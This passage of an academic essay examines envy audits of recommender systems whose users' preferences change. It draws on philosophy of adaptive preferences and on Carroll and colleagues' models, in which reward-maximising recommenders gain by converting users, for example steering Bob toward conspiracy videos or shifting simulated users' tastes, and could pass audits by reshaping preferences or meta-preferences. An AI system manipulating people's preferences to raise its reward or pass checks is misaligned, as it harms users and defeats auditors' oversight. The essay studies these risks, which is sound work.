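Amartya Sen raised a similar objection to measuring poverty by how satisfied people are. People who have long lived with hardship often stop longing for what they can't have, because the longing would be unbearable. Sen cited a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, though there was little reason to think the widows were healthier.

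On an invented job site, two users, Dina and Erik, have the same engineering degree. Dina initially values engineering jobs at 0.8 and administrative jobs at 0.6. One in ten of the listings she gets is for an engineering job and the rest are for administrative jobs, while Erik gets the reverse. Her interests shift by the same rule as m's tastes, again with a step size of 0.1.

| | Dina's value for her own stream | Her value for Erik's stream | Does she envy Erik? |
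| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.62 | 0.78 | yes, by 0.16 |
| After ten listings | 0.82 | 0.56 | no |

Ten listings are enough to reverse the verdict, though the site still shows Dina few engineering posts. With a step size of 0.01, reversing it takes nearly forty listings.

Part of the problem is what the auditor counts as a reward. An audit that counts only clicks leaves out each job's pay and prospects, so it could miss that Dina prefers Erik's combination of work and income even though she no longer clicks on engineering posts. Dworkin's envy test covers occupation and wealth together, so it would detect that envy. Dina may also have stopped clicking because her listings led her to believe, falsely, that few employers want engineers, and not because her tastes changed. The adaptive-preference objection applies to the remaining case, where Dina knows the facts and still prefers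 administration, pay included, because of what the site showed her.

Even then, Dina differs somewhat from the fox, who knows about the grapes and has a motive for belittling them. She may just see so few engineering listings that she no longer thinks of those jobs. Still, in the model, five engineering listings in a row would restore her original ranking, and by Elster's standard, a change that reverses so easily looks more like adaptation than learning.

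### In defence of adapted preferences

Adapting to one's options is often sensible. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and he proposes to identify those preferences by whether the person endorses them. To borrow Arneson's example, someone with no talent for singing does well to lose interest in an operatic career. If engineering jobs were really scarce, Dina would be wise to look for other kinds of work.

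But engineering jobs are not scarce in the example, since the site has plenty to show Erik. Dina may be responding reasonably to her listings even if the site chose them unreasonably. Bruckner's argument gives her a reason to act on her current preferences, but it does not excuse the site for having narrowed her options.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader examines how outsiders treat people who have adapted to bad conditions. She argues that it is insulting to assume such people can't judge for themselves. Many have chosen the best option available and know what they gave up, and an outsider who disregards their preferences may take away something they value. But Khader is suspicious of preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that arose in conditions hostile to it, and she wants outsiders to work with the people concerned to decide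 what should change.

An auditor who discounted Dina's preference could easily make this mistake. She may have turned to administration because the hours suit her, and an audit would record the same reactions whatever her reason. The auditor can avoid insulting her by criticising the site instead. However good her present reasons are, the site showed different jobs to two people with the same degree when one of them would have preferred the other's listings.

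Khader's emphasis on flourishing also suggests when an audit can rely on current preferences. Few people would say that a listener flourishes less with pop than with jazz, so there is little besides Ana's own taste by which to judge her music recommendations. Work affects people's income, independence and later opportunities whether or not they care about these things, so a lack of envy over job recommendations is much weaker evidence that the recommender serves them well.

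### A model with changing reward functions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes what can go wrong when a system serves whatever preferences people have at the time. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step t, the world is in state s_t, the system takes action a_t, the world moves to state s_{t+1}, and the system receives a reward. Ordinarily, one fixed function R determines the rewards.

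Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as s. A system that judges each step by the person's cognitive state at that step maximises the real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t from 0 to H − 1

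where H is the number of steps the system plans for. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because users give each click from their state of mind at that moment.

In the main example, a system can either expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially objects to such content, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure is then worth 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total from exposing him at every step is

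−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Converting Bob and keeping him converted gives a total real-time reward of −100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three and 800 over ten. It is therefore the best policy by real-time reward for any horizon longer than two steps. Bob's original self would never want to see the videos, even after a conversion, while his converted self would always want to.

Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. They also prove that the result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose a person can have two reward functions and the system can permanently switch them from one to the other. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it could without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always leads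 it to make the switch. This is because a one-off loss of reward, however large, eventually becomes negligible.

The mathematics doesn't settle whether the switch is bad because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If the videos were piano lessons that Bob dreaded at first and later loved, most people would be glad that somebody pushed him through the first one. An auditor who has only Bob's reactions can't tell the piano lessons from the conspiracy theories.

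### From optimising a system to auditing one

Suppose another user gets no conspiracy videos, and an auditor asks whether Bob would prefer that user's stream. He would before the first exposure but not by the second step, so the system passes from then on. The real-time total at that point is still only 0, because it includes the −100. An audit by current preferences doesn't add up past rewards, so Bob's initial objection stops affecting the result even sooner.

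If people treat a late audit as a verdict on everything the system has done, it comes closer to another objective that Carroll and colleagues examine, the final reward, which judges every step by the preferences the person ends up with. By that standard even the first exposure counts as 100, and converting Bob is optimal with a horizon of a single step. (Judging every step by his initial preferences has drawbacks of its own.)

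The incentive to influence people only partly carries over to audits. An auditor doesn't choose what Bob sees, and measuring his envy doesn't create an incentive to change his preferences. That incentive arises if passing the audit becomes a goal, for instance because the company trains its recommender on audit results or keeps whichever version passes. Even then, the company could pass by giving users better streams instead of changing their preferences.

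An audit at a single date avoids one problem with the real-time objective, because it doesn't have to combine the preferences of a user's earlier and later selves. To reach a total of 800, the system has to subtract the original Bob's dislike from the converted Bob's enjoyment, which assumes that both are on the same scale. Broome's whisky example gives reason to distrust that assumption.

But an audit can also reward a kind of influence that the real-time objective would discourage. Suppose a user values their own stream at 0.6 and someone else's at 0.8, and the system then lowers these values to 0.5 and 0.4. A recommender that maximises real-time reward would avoid this change because it loses 0.1 on every recommendation. A recommender trained only to pass envy audits would succeed by making the change, because the user no longer envies anyone, even though they like both streams less.

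## Judging envy by initial preferences or by those formed without the recommender

A recommender can't pass by lowering a user's opinion of everybody's stream if the auditor compares streams by what the user wanted before the system had any influence. A user who first valued their own stream at 0.6 and someone else's at 0.8 still envies that person by 0.2, however far the system has since lowered both values. With h₀ for an empty history, the condition is

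u^m(π^n | h₀) ≤ u^m(π^m | h₀) + ε.

The company controls only the two streams in this inequality, so it can change the verdict only by changing what it recommends. User m, who wanted B and got A, envies n by 0.366 on the first day and by the same amount after being shown A a thousand times. On the job site, an auditor would find Dina's envy of Erik whenever they ran the audit. This is the main argument for initial preferences, and it is strong as long as the change in tastes is the problem.

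### A listener who came to love jazz

An audit based on initial preferences can find envy even when nothing went wrong. Suppose Grace joins a music service valuing pop at 0.8 and jazz at 0.6, and the service plays her jazz. Under Dean and Morgenstern's update rule with a step size of 0.1, twenty songs raise her value for jazz to 0.98 and lower her value for pop to 0.19. She now buys jazz records and goes to concerts. An auditor who uses her initial preferences will still find every year that she envies a pop listener by 0.20, four times the tolerance.

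If the company responded by giving her the pop stream, she would at first lose 0.79 per song. In the model, seventeen pop songs would restore her old ranking. The audit would then have given the company a reason to reshape her tastes a second time, even though it was meant to discourage such reshaping.

The service gave Grace something other than what she most wanted when she joined, but only for four songs, after which she preferred jazz. An audit based on current preferences stops counting a fault like this as soon as the user adapts, while one based on initial preferences keeps counting it indefinitely.

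Grace's numbers follow the same pattern as Dina's. Each at first preferred what someone else was getting and came to prefer what she got. Anyone who thinks that only Dina has a complaint needs a reason from outside the model, such as the importance of jobs to people's later lives.

### What "initial" means for a lifelong user

The argument for using initial preferences depends on the audited system not having produced them. A new user of one video service may have spent ten years on another, which helped form their tastes. An auditor of the new service can still use those tastes as a starting point, since the new service didn't shape them, but these initial preferences have already been influenced by another service.

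If someone has watched recommended videos on the same service since the age of three, their only preferences from before the recommender are a toddler's. It would be absurd to judge their feed at thirty by those. An audit could use their preferences at eighteen instead, but by then the system has had fifteen years to shape them. A company free to choose the date could also choose one after most of the change had happened.

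In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that earlier recommenders may already have pushed users to extremes. They propose using two neural networks to estimate the history swap. One infers a user's earliest preferences from their later behavior, and the other simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. On simulated users, the first network did about as well as an exact calculation made with knowledge of how the users change, and the second did somewhat worse. But the records began with each user's first contact with the platform and covered only ten steps, so the test falls far short of recovering the tastes an adult had before growing up with recommenders.

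### Natural preferences in a simulation

Tastes change as people grow up, even without a recommender. An auditor could therefore judge envy by natural preferences, the ones a user would have now if the recommender had never selected content for them. Nobody can observe these, but Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate them for simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up.

The simulation represents tastes and items as arrows of fixed length, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, and gives each arrow's direction as an angle on a circle. At each step the recommender shows a mix of items and the user picks one, usually something they value or something the mix contains a lot of. The user then expects future feeds to resemble this one and drifts toward tastes that such feeds would satisfy. (The rule comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences.)

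In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, all users start with preferences near 130°. The simulation is designed so that users choose more predictably when their preferences are around 80° or, even more so, around 270°. Predictable users are easier to satisfy, so a recommender that plans ahead can gain by shifting users' preferences to 270°, far from where they began.

A real company sees only what it showed people and what they picked, so Carroll and colleagues trained their model on that information alone. They used 7,500 simulated histories for training and another 2,500 for testing. At each step, the model estimates how likely the user is to have each possible set of preferences. It then predicts the user's next choice using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices in the training histories. To forecast the effect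 of an untried recommender, the model takes a feed from that recommender, samples a choice from its own predictions, adds both to the user's history and repeats. The model's estimates of preferences were nearly as good as those of an exact calculation that used the true rule for how preferences change. The model needs a roughly correct rule for choices, because otherwise the same clicks could reflect many different preferences.

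Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change of preference. They list a few changes they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the user picks at step t, u_t is the user's actual preferences, and u_t^safe is the preferences the same user would have had under the safe shift. D is large if people enjoy items that they wouldn't have enjoyed with the safe preferences. One safe shift is no change, so that u_t^safe is the user's initial preferences. The other is natural change, which would ideally be the change in a person who could take in all existing content and fully control how their own tastes developed. No such person exists, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who receives random recommendations.

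They then compared several recommenders. One maximizes satisfaction at the next step only. Another uses reinforcement learning to maximize total satisfaction over time. A penalized version of the second maximizes the sum of the same items' scores under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The table gives total satisfaction per user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Next step only | Reinforcement learning, unpenalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
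| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized learner scores highest when judged by users' current preferences and lowest when judged by their initial or natural preferences. Its users are very satisfied with items that they would, on balance, have slightly disliked when they started. The penalty lowers current satisfaction by about 30% but greatly raises scores by initial and natural preferences. Even the system that looks only one step ahead shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less.

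These figures come from the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same unpenalized learner with their trained model, they got 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, instead of −0.08 and −1.09. The penalized version still scored better, so the model was good enough for choosing between the two. But both estimates had the wrong sign, and an auditor, who has to compare a figure with a fixed tolerance, would need much more accurate ones. Carroll and colleagues also say they set up the simulation so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change people, which it may not always be able to do in real services.

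### From satisfaction to envy

None of the figures in the table measures envy. Each shows how much users like their own items, and envy also requires somebody else's. An envy version would take one of user m's sets of preferences, u^J, and compute

E_J(m, n) = (1/T) Σ_t u_t^J · (x_t^n − x_t^m)

where x_t^m is the item m receives at step t, x_t^n is the item n receives, and T is the number of steps. The system passes if E_J(m, n) is at most ε for every pair of users. Putting m's current, initial or natural preferences in place of u^J gives three audits of the same two streams. (If users choose from a list, as in the simulation, the auditor also has to decide which of m's tastes would do the choosing from n's list.)

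Low satisfaction doesn't imply envy. The simulated users all started with similar tastes, and the unpenalized learner moved them to the same region, so their feeds were presumably much alike. If so, E_J is close to zero for all three sets of preferences, and the system passes every version of the audit despite its score of −1.09. An audit by initial or natural preferences can catch a system that gives m what n would have liked and then changes m's mind, but not one that changes everybody in the same way, because then no user's stream is better than another's.

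### Lock-in and the unhappy poet

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues examine what happens if a system maximizes reward as judged by a person's initial cognitive state, θ₀:

U_IR = Σ_t R_{θ₀}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

One danger is lock-in, in which the system keeps people as they were. In one example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences at the outset. If he approved of unhealthy habits of thought at that time, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would soon have questioned them on his own. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when his recommender learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy videos and try to convert him back if he loses interest. Relearning preferences periodically may not help, because a person who is locked in will express the same ones again.

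An audit by initial preferences could indirectly lock users into those preferences if a company kept whichever version of its recommender passed, since that version would suit what users used to prefer. Resetting the starting date each January would not solve this, because each new set of "initial" preferences would already reflect the recommender's influence.

Maximizing initial preferences can also change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. The best policy by his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although every step is then worth −10 by his new preferences. An envy audit that used initial preferences would go wrong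 in the same way. It would find that Derek envies a user whose stream is full of encouragement to write, and a company that gave him that stream would make him miserable.

Natural preferences avoid some of the lock-in. Charlie would have questioned his habits anyway, so a system that judges by what he would have wanted without it will stop encouraging them. Carroll and colleagues write this objective as

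Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where π_noop is a policy of doing nothing. Each step gets the average of the rewards from all the states the person might have been in by then, weighted by how likely each state was. This doesn't help Derek, who without the assistant would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

It also leaves out any improvement that only the system could have produced. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots. If Grace would never have come across much jazz without the service, her natural preferences are still close to her initial ones, and an auditor who used them would again report that she envies the pop listener.

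### How natural a random feed is

People without a recommender hear what friends play them, what the radio plays and what they search for, rather than a random selection of songs. A random feed stops the system from choosing songs for people, but the songs they hear can still change their tastes. The simulated users who received random recommendations drifted from their starting tastes toward the region at 80°.

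The drift can be extreme in the model of self-reinforcing taste. Dean and Morgenstern report earlier work on the same update rule showing that even when everyone sees the same randomly chosen items, the population almost certainly splits into two opposite camps in the long run. To see why, suppose each recommendation to user m is A or B with equal probability. Showings of A and B cancel out, so only one item's lead over the other matters, and that lead tends to grow over time. After 100 random recommendations there is a 31% chance that m prefers A, although m started out preferring B. After 10,000 the chance is 48%, so m's "natural" preference is by then almost entirely a matter of chance, and in about four cases out of five m values one item at least nine times as much as the other.

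Averaging over many such lotteries, as Carroll and colleagues do in the simulation, keeps the verdict from depending on a single random outcome. But averaging the preferences of people who love A and people who love B may produce preferences that m could never have developed.

Other baselines also have problems. According to Carroll and colleagues, studies of how algorithms amplify content on social media most often use a reverse-chronological feed as the baseline, though some use a different recommender or no platform at all. They add that researchers still dispute which is best. A chronological feed makes sense where people choose whom to follow, but it favors whoever posts most, and it has no obvious equivalent for a catalogue of old songs. It may also carry over the algorithm's past influence, as the experiment on X suggested.

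Comparing users with people who stay off the service seems closest to life without the recommender, but many of those people will use a competitor that also has one. Someone who uses no such service may never have heard most of the music in Ana's stream or Ben's, and so may have no settled preference between the two streams.

The best baseline probably depends on the service. On a job site, a random sample of the vacancies in Dina's area reasonably approximates what she would see if nobody selected listings for her, and it is fairly close to the ideal of a person who can see everything. Music catalogues contain millions of songs that few people would ever look for, so a random sample is very different from what people ordinarily hear. An auditor of a music service would do better to report the verdict under more than one baseline than to call any of them natural.

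### Whether past preferences have authority over the present

Even an auditor with a perfect record of Grace's early tastes would need a reason to weigh them against her current ones. Parfit held that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. On that view, no one has a reason to satisfy Grace's old preference for pop if she no longer cares about it. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts that Parfit's case for this view succeeds.

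That seems right for Grace but less so for Bob, and a distinction in Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) helps explain why. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, such as wanting to marry only if you will still be glad of it once married. Ideals are not, so someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which they have stopped caring about honesty. Grace presumably wanted pop only for as long as she would enjoy it, so her old preference lapsed when her taste changed. Bob wanted to avoid conspiracy videos even if he came to like them, and his later enthusiasm doesn't cancel that wish. An auditor can't use early clicks to tell these two kinds of preference apart, because Grace skipping a jazz song and Bob skipping a conspiracy video leave the same record.

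Some philosophers think that fulfilling a desire a person no longer has, like Bob's, adds to that person's well-being now. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk summary, argues that people who equate well-being with getting what one wants must reject this view. If that is correct, Bob's old wish may still matter as something the service should have respected when he had it, but not as a measure of how well off he is today.

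Natural preferences face a different objection, since nobody ever had them. Bykvist argues that how good a life is for someone doesn't depend on how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. On this view, an auditor can learn nothing about how good Ana's stream is for her from what she would think of it if she had never used the service. Bykvist would instead compare how a person feels about one life while leading it with how they would feel about another while leading that one. For user m, this comparison is the history swap, so m may have lost out even by Bykvist's standard, though Broome has doubts about comparing satisfaction across two sets of tastes. Bykvist assumes, for simplicity, that people's attitudes stay constant throughout each life, so the argument applies directly to natural preferences but only by analogy to preferences a person had and then lost.

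Past preferences could also count to some degree. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) ties the moral weight of personal identity to the strength of a person's psychological connection to their earlier self, and weak connections make past commitments less binding. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves* compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that passes from one member to the next. The current head may give their own projects some extra weight but still has obligations to the others.

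On this approach, the verdict depends on the weights. Grace, after her twenty jazz songs, envies the pop listener by more than the tolerance only if her initial preferences get at least 85% of the weight. For m, after ten showings of A, any weight over 51% is enough. Pettigrew argues for giving more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to that of the present self, which is plausible for someone planning their own life. In an audit this would be perverse, because the more a recommender changed its users, the less their earlier preferences would count against it.

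Pettigrew also gives a reason to listen to earlier selves that is less open to this abuse. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves*, people may have to take a past self's values into account if they now benefit from sacrifices that self made. For example, a pianist who enjoys playing owes something to the child who practised. Ana's early weeks of unwanted pop are harder to see as a sacrifice, since she didn't choose them for the sake of the listener she became.

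Doctors and families face a version of this problem with patients who have lost much of their mental capacity. On one view discussed in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, a person's present perspective has authority as long as they can still value things, and their former values matter only once they can't. Grace can still value things, so on this view her old tastes don't matter in deciding what she should hear next. The article itself holds that past values can bear on a person's present interests, but that neither the past nor the present perspective needs exclusive authority.

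Even if Ana no longer minds how the service treated her in her first weeks, others may still have reason to care. Parfit observes that most people look back on their own past suffering without distress, but would be very upset to learn that their mother had suffered for months before she died, even though that suffering is also over. The asymmetry is weaker if the mother is alive and no longer minds. Unwanted songs are far less serious than months of pain, but the auditor, like the mother's child, is judging someone else's past. Ana's indifference gives the auditor some reason to mind less, but it doesn't show that the service treated her as well as it treated Ben.

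An auditor could also ask whether users would agree to the recommender's influence both before and after it changes their preferences. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a popular test that allows a government to steer people's choices if this leaves them better off by their own judgment. But people may approve afterward only because the steering changed their values. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, Pettigrew's stricter test requires people to judge the influence beneficial both before and after it happens. Grace already liked jazz when she joined and might well have agreed to hear more of it, but Bob would have refused.

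## Judging envy by preferences endorsed on reflection

Asking people what they think of a change in their tastes can separate cases that look identical in click records. Grace is glad that she came to love jazz, whereas Bob would have refused the videos that converted him. An audit could therefore judge envy by endorsed preferences, the ones a user would stand by after informed reflection, including reflection on how they arose. This definition combines several ideas that philosophers usually keep apart and that lead to different tests.

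### Why causes are not enough

Ashton and Franklin object to methods that consider only which preference changes the recommender caused, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown that a system loses its incentive to change users if it picks content by the preferences they would have had without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had penalised a simulated recommender for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues had proposed training a system so that it can't use a change in the user as a means to reward.

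Ashton and Franklin object that some people like the way content changes them. Suppose Hugo joins Grace's music service with the same tastes as hers and hears the same twenty jazz songs. His tastes shift from pop to jazz exactly as hers did. Grace had hoped to learn about jazz, but Hugo plays in a pop band and wanted to keep loving the music he plays. They have the same initial preferences, natural preferences and shift, so any penalty that spares Grace's shift also spares Hugo's. A better estimate of the baseline wouldn't help, because they differ in what they think of the change.

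This seems right, though it shows only that causal baselines are insufficient. An auditor can't ask Hugo about the change in his tastes without knowing that the service changed them.

Ashton and Franklin call a preference about another preference a meta-preference, and they sort people's reactions into four kinds:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves of that reaction | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
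| Disapproves of that reaction | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who enjoys it and is glad they do has a righteous pleasure. A person can also dislike exercise and wish they didn't. Clicks can help an auditor infer whether a user likes something, but they provide little evidence of whether the user endorses that preference on reflection.

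People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. Wanting to change a taste differs from disapproving of it, since a person can feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it. People mostly welcome changes in taste that they bring about themselves through learning and experience, and object to changes that somebody else engineers without their permission.

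### Approving of a preference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of such attitudes in 1971. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. According to Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt, such addicts can meaningfully describe the force that makes them take the drug as not their own. Frankfurt contrasts them with the "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them leads to action.

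Irene, a hypothetical reader, gets a news feed of 80% outrage articles (written to make readers angry at somebody) and 20% calm reports, while another reader, Jonas, gets the reverse. Irene opens 70% of the outrage articles she is sent and 40% of the calm ones. Measured by clicks, her feed is worth 0.64 to her and Jonas's would be worth 0.46, so an audit finds no envy. But most nights she regrets what she has read, and on reflection she would rather have a feed like Jonas's.

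One way to test for this kind of envy is to use the tastes a person wants to have. Write u₂^m(π) for the utility that stream π would have for user m with those tastes. The system passes if

u₂^m(π^n) ≤ u₂^m(π^m) + ε for all users m and n.

If Irene would like to be someone who opens 20% of outrage articles and 70% of calm ones, her own stream is worth 0.30 by that standard and Jonas's is worth 0.60, so she envies him by 0.30.

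However, Irene isn't yet the person she would like to be. Wanting to like mushrooms is different from wanting a plate of them tonight, and a reader who wishes she enjoyed calm reports may find a whole evening of them dull. A more cautious version keeps Irene's actual tastes and gives less weight to the ones she disowns. Let w be the share of its value that a regretted click keeps. The two streams differ by 60 percentage points in their mix, so her envy is

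0.6 × (0.4 − 0.7w).

With w = 0, she envies Jonas by 0.24. With w = 0.5, the envy is 0.03, which is within the tolerance of 0.05, and with w = 1 there is none. The verdict changes at about w = 0.45. Frankfurt's account explains what it means to disown a desire, but it gives an auditor no way to choose w.

Judging envy by preferences endorsed on reflection also doesn't work for users who have never considered whether they endorse their preferences. An auditor who assumed that they do would protect them less well than users who have reflected, though they may be just as badly served.

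A recommender can fail this test even if it has never changed anyone's preferences. If outrage attracted Irene just as strongly before she joined, she doesn't envy Jonas by her initial, natural or current preferences, and the feed fails only because she doesn't endorse those preferences on reflection. The company could send her the calmer stream it already produces for Jonas. It might reply that curing its readers' weaknesses isn't its job, but sending her that stream doesn't require a cure.

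### What a better-informed user would want

Irene's regret could itself rest on a mistake, such as thinking that the angry articles leave her misinformed when they are as accurate as the calm ones. Another reader may enjoy outrage without guilt but would lose interest on learning that half the stories were invented. So the preferences a reader approves of may not be the ones she would have if she were well informed.

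Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) instead considers what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want.

The difference matters for recommendations. A fully informed Irene already knows what is in every article, so she might want to read none of them. Railton's version lets her advise the actual Irene, who hasn't read them. If u₊^m(π) measures how much a fully informed m would want the actual m to receive π, the condition is

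u₊^m(π^n) ≤ u₊^m(π^m) + ε for all m and n.

Critics of Dworkin have given reasons to prefer informed wants to observed choices. In a thesis on Dworkin's theory, Orsolya Reich reports the philosopher Colin Macleod's distinction between two kinds of mistake. People can be wrong about what sort of life is worth living, or they can be right about that and wrong about what they need for it. John Bennett's example, which Reich also reports, fits the second kind. Many people pay more for a heavily advertised painkiller than for the cheapest brand, though they only want to relieve the pain. Clicking on an exaggerated headline is a similar mistake, and information can correct it without anyone judging the reader's aims. It is far less clear that facts could correct a mistake about what is worth caring about.

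Bennett also raises the difficulty that people don't have settled preferences between options that are very unfamiliar to them. Information may not remove this difficulty. If Irene has read angry news for ten years, a description of Jonas's feed may not be enough for her to tell whether she prefers it to her own.

### Approving of how a preference arose

A person can also be happy with a taste but unhappy about how they got it. Hugo might one day admit that he loves jazz, think it worth loving, and still resent the service for changing him without asking. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) defends a standard based on origins, on which preferences are authentic if they have no covert explanation, and only the satisfaction of authentic preferences makes people's lives go well. How demanding this standard is depends on what counts as covert. If the word covered every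 cause a person is unaware of, hardly any taste would qualify as authentic, since few people can explain why they like jazz. A narrower reading would exclude only tastes produced by influences that work because the person doesn't know about them.

Approval of a process doesn't rank any streams, so a test based on it needs two steps. The auditor first finds out whether m, knowing how the history h^m shaped their tastes, accepts that process. The judging preferences are then

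- m's current preferences, u^m(π | h^m), if m accepts it;
- some other set, such as m's initial preferences, u^m(π | h₀), if m does not.

Grace accepts what happened, so the auditor uses her current preferences and finds no envy. Hugo doesn't, so the auditor uses his initial preferences and finds that he envies a pop listener by 0.20. The test thus distinguishes Grace from Hugo, which no causal baseline could do. It also has the defects of whichever preferences it falls back on, and someone who has used the service since early childhood may have no sensible earlier preferences to use.

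Ashton and Franklin would rather have the recommender ask users for consent beforehand. If it could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could check that they were comfortable with the change, as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. But nobody knows the effects that precisely, and they may be too small to ask about one at a time. Consent to a general direction, such as "teach me about jazz", is more realistic.

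Their other suggestion is easier to put into practice. The system could tell users what it thinks they like and let them correct it. If it infers from someone's recent viewing that they like 1970s musicals, and they say this doesn't reflect their taste, it can treat the viewing as an anomaly. Users are asked about the preference rather than how it formed, which is probably an advantage. Carroll and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper on manipulation that people are often wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes.

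Ashton and Franklin concede that none of this would make manipulation impossible, because a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first. Suppose Irene's feed begins to include articles arguing that good citizens ought to be angry all the time, and she comes to agree and stops regretting her clicks on outrage. An auditor who had been ignoring those clicks because she regretted them would now count them in full, and her envy of 0.24 would disappear even though the proportion of outrage in her feed had not changed.

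They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without affecting their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness can change the wish itself. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. Judging envy by what people think of their meta-preferences doesn't solve the problem, since a system could influence those attitudes too.

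### Cravings and fair conditions

Dworkin holds people responsible for most of their tastes, but he makes an exception that fits Irene well. Clayton describes Dworkin's example of a man who can't bear tap water and insists on bottled, but accepts that there is no good reason for this and would gladly be rid of the taste. Dworkin would in principle compensate him, because a taste that a person disowns is an obstacle to their idea of a successful life, rather than part of it as an endorsed taste would be, and so counts as one of their circumstances.

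On this view, a news service can't cite Irene's clicks on outrage as proof that her feed suits her, because her craving for outrage is something she has to cope with, like a bad knee. She can also envy other people's tastes, not only their feeds. Clayton's version of the theory lets people count a taste as a disadvantage if they would prefer to have somebody else's, and Irene would happily take Jonas's taste along with his feed. The service can only give her the feed, but that might be enough to change her taste.

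Dworkin thought that disowned tastes were exceptional. They may be less so on services that learn what people find hard to resist.

He also limits which endorsed tastes count. In chapter 3 of *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) he adds a principle of authenticity, under which people must have had ample opportunity to form and review their convictions before the auction starts. Reich wants to exclude preferences that are self-protective responses to oppression, such as those of a wife who sees no way to leave her marriage and comes to like housework. He also wants to exclude preferences that result from manipulation, or from a wrong idea of how large a share one will be entitled to. Dina's case resembles the last kind if the job site has led her to believe that hardly anyone is hiring engineers.

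Dworkin's envy test starts from the assumption that people formed their preferences under fair conditions, and then checks whether anyone would prefer another person's share. It therefore doesn't detect unfair conditions. This principle partly answers Arnsperger's complaint that Dworkin left the nature of these preferences unclear, though it came long after the original theory. An envy audit of a recommender has no preliminary step that addresses how preferences were formed.

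Reich describes one way to picture the step, in which people bid, live with the result for a while, and may then ask for another round. Only the last round counts as the auction, and the rounds continue until nobody wants to change their bids, because everyone is, in Dworkin's phrase, "satisfied with the formation of their personality".

A recommender could offer something similar by letting users try one another's streams until nobody wants to switch again. But if tastes adapt as they do in Dean and Morgenstern's model, the trials can end too early. User m, who gets A from the start, would be content after six showings and see no reason to ask for another round, even though m would have been content at once with B from the start. Because the trials stop whenever users are satisfied, they can't show which start was better.

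The conditions therefore have to be fair by some standard other than how satisfied people end up. This is hard because, as Macleod points out, people need resources to form preferences, and for a listener those resources are largely the songs they get to hear. To judge whether the streams are fair, an auditor has to ask whether the tastes are authentic, which depends on whether earlier streams were fair. One way to avoid this circularity is to give all new users the same broad sample for their first weeks, make later changes easy to see and undo, and only then apply the envy test. This would prevent two people who want the same thing from starting with different opportunities to discover it, but it wouldn't help people whose tastes a service has already shaped.

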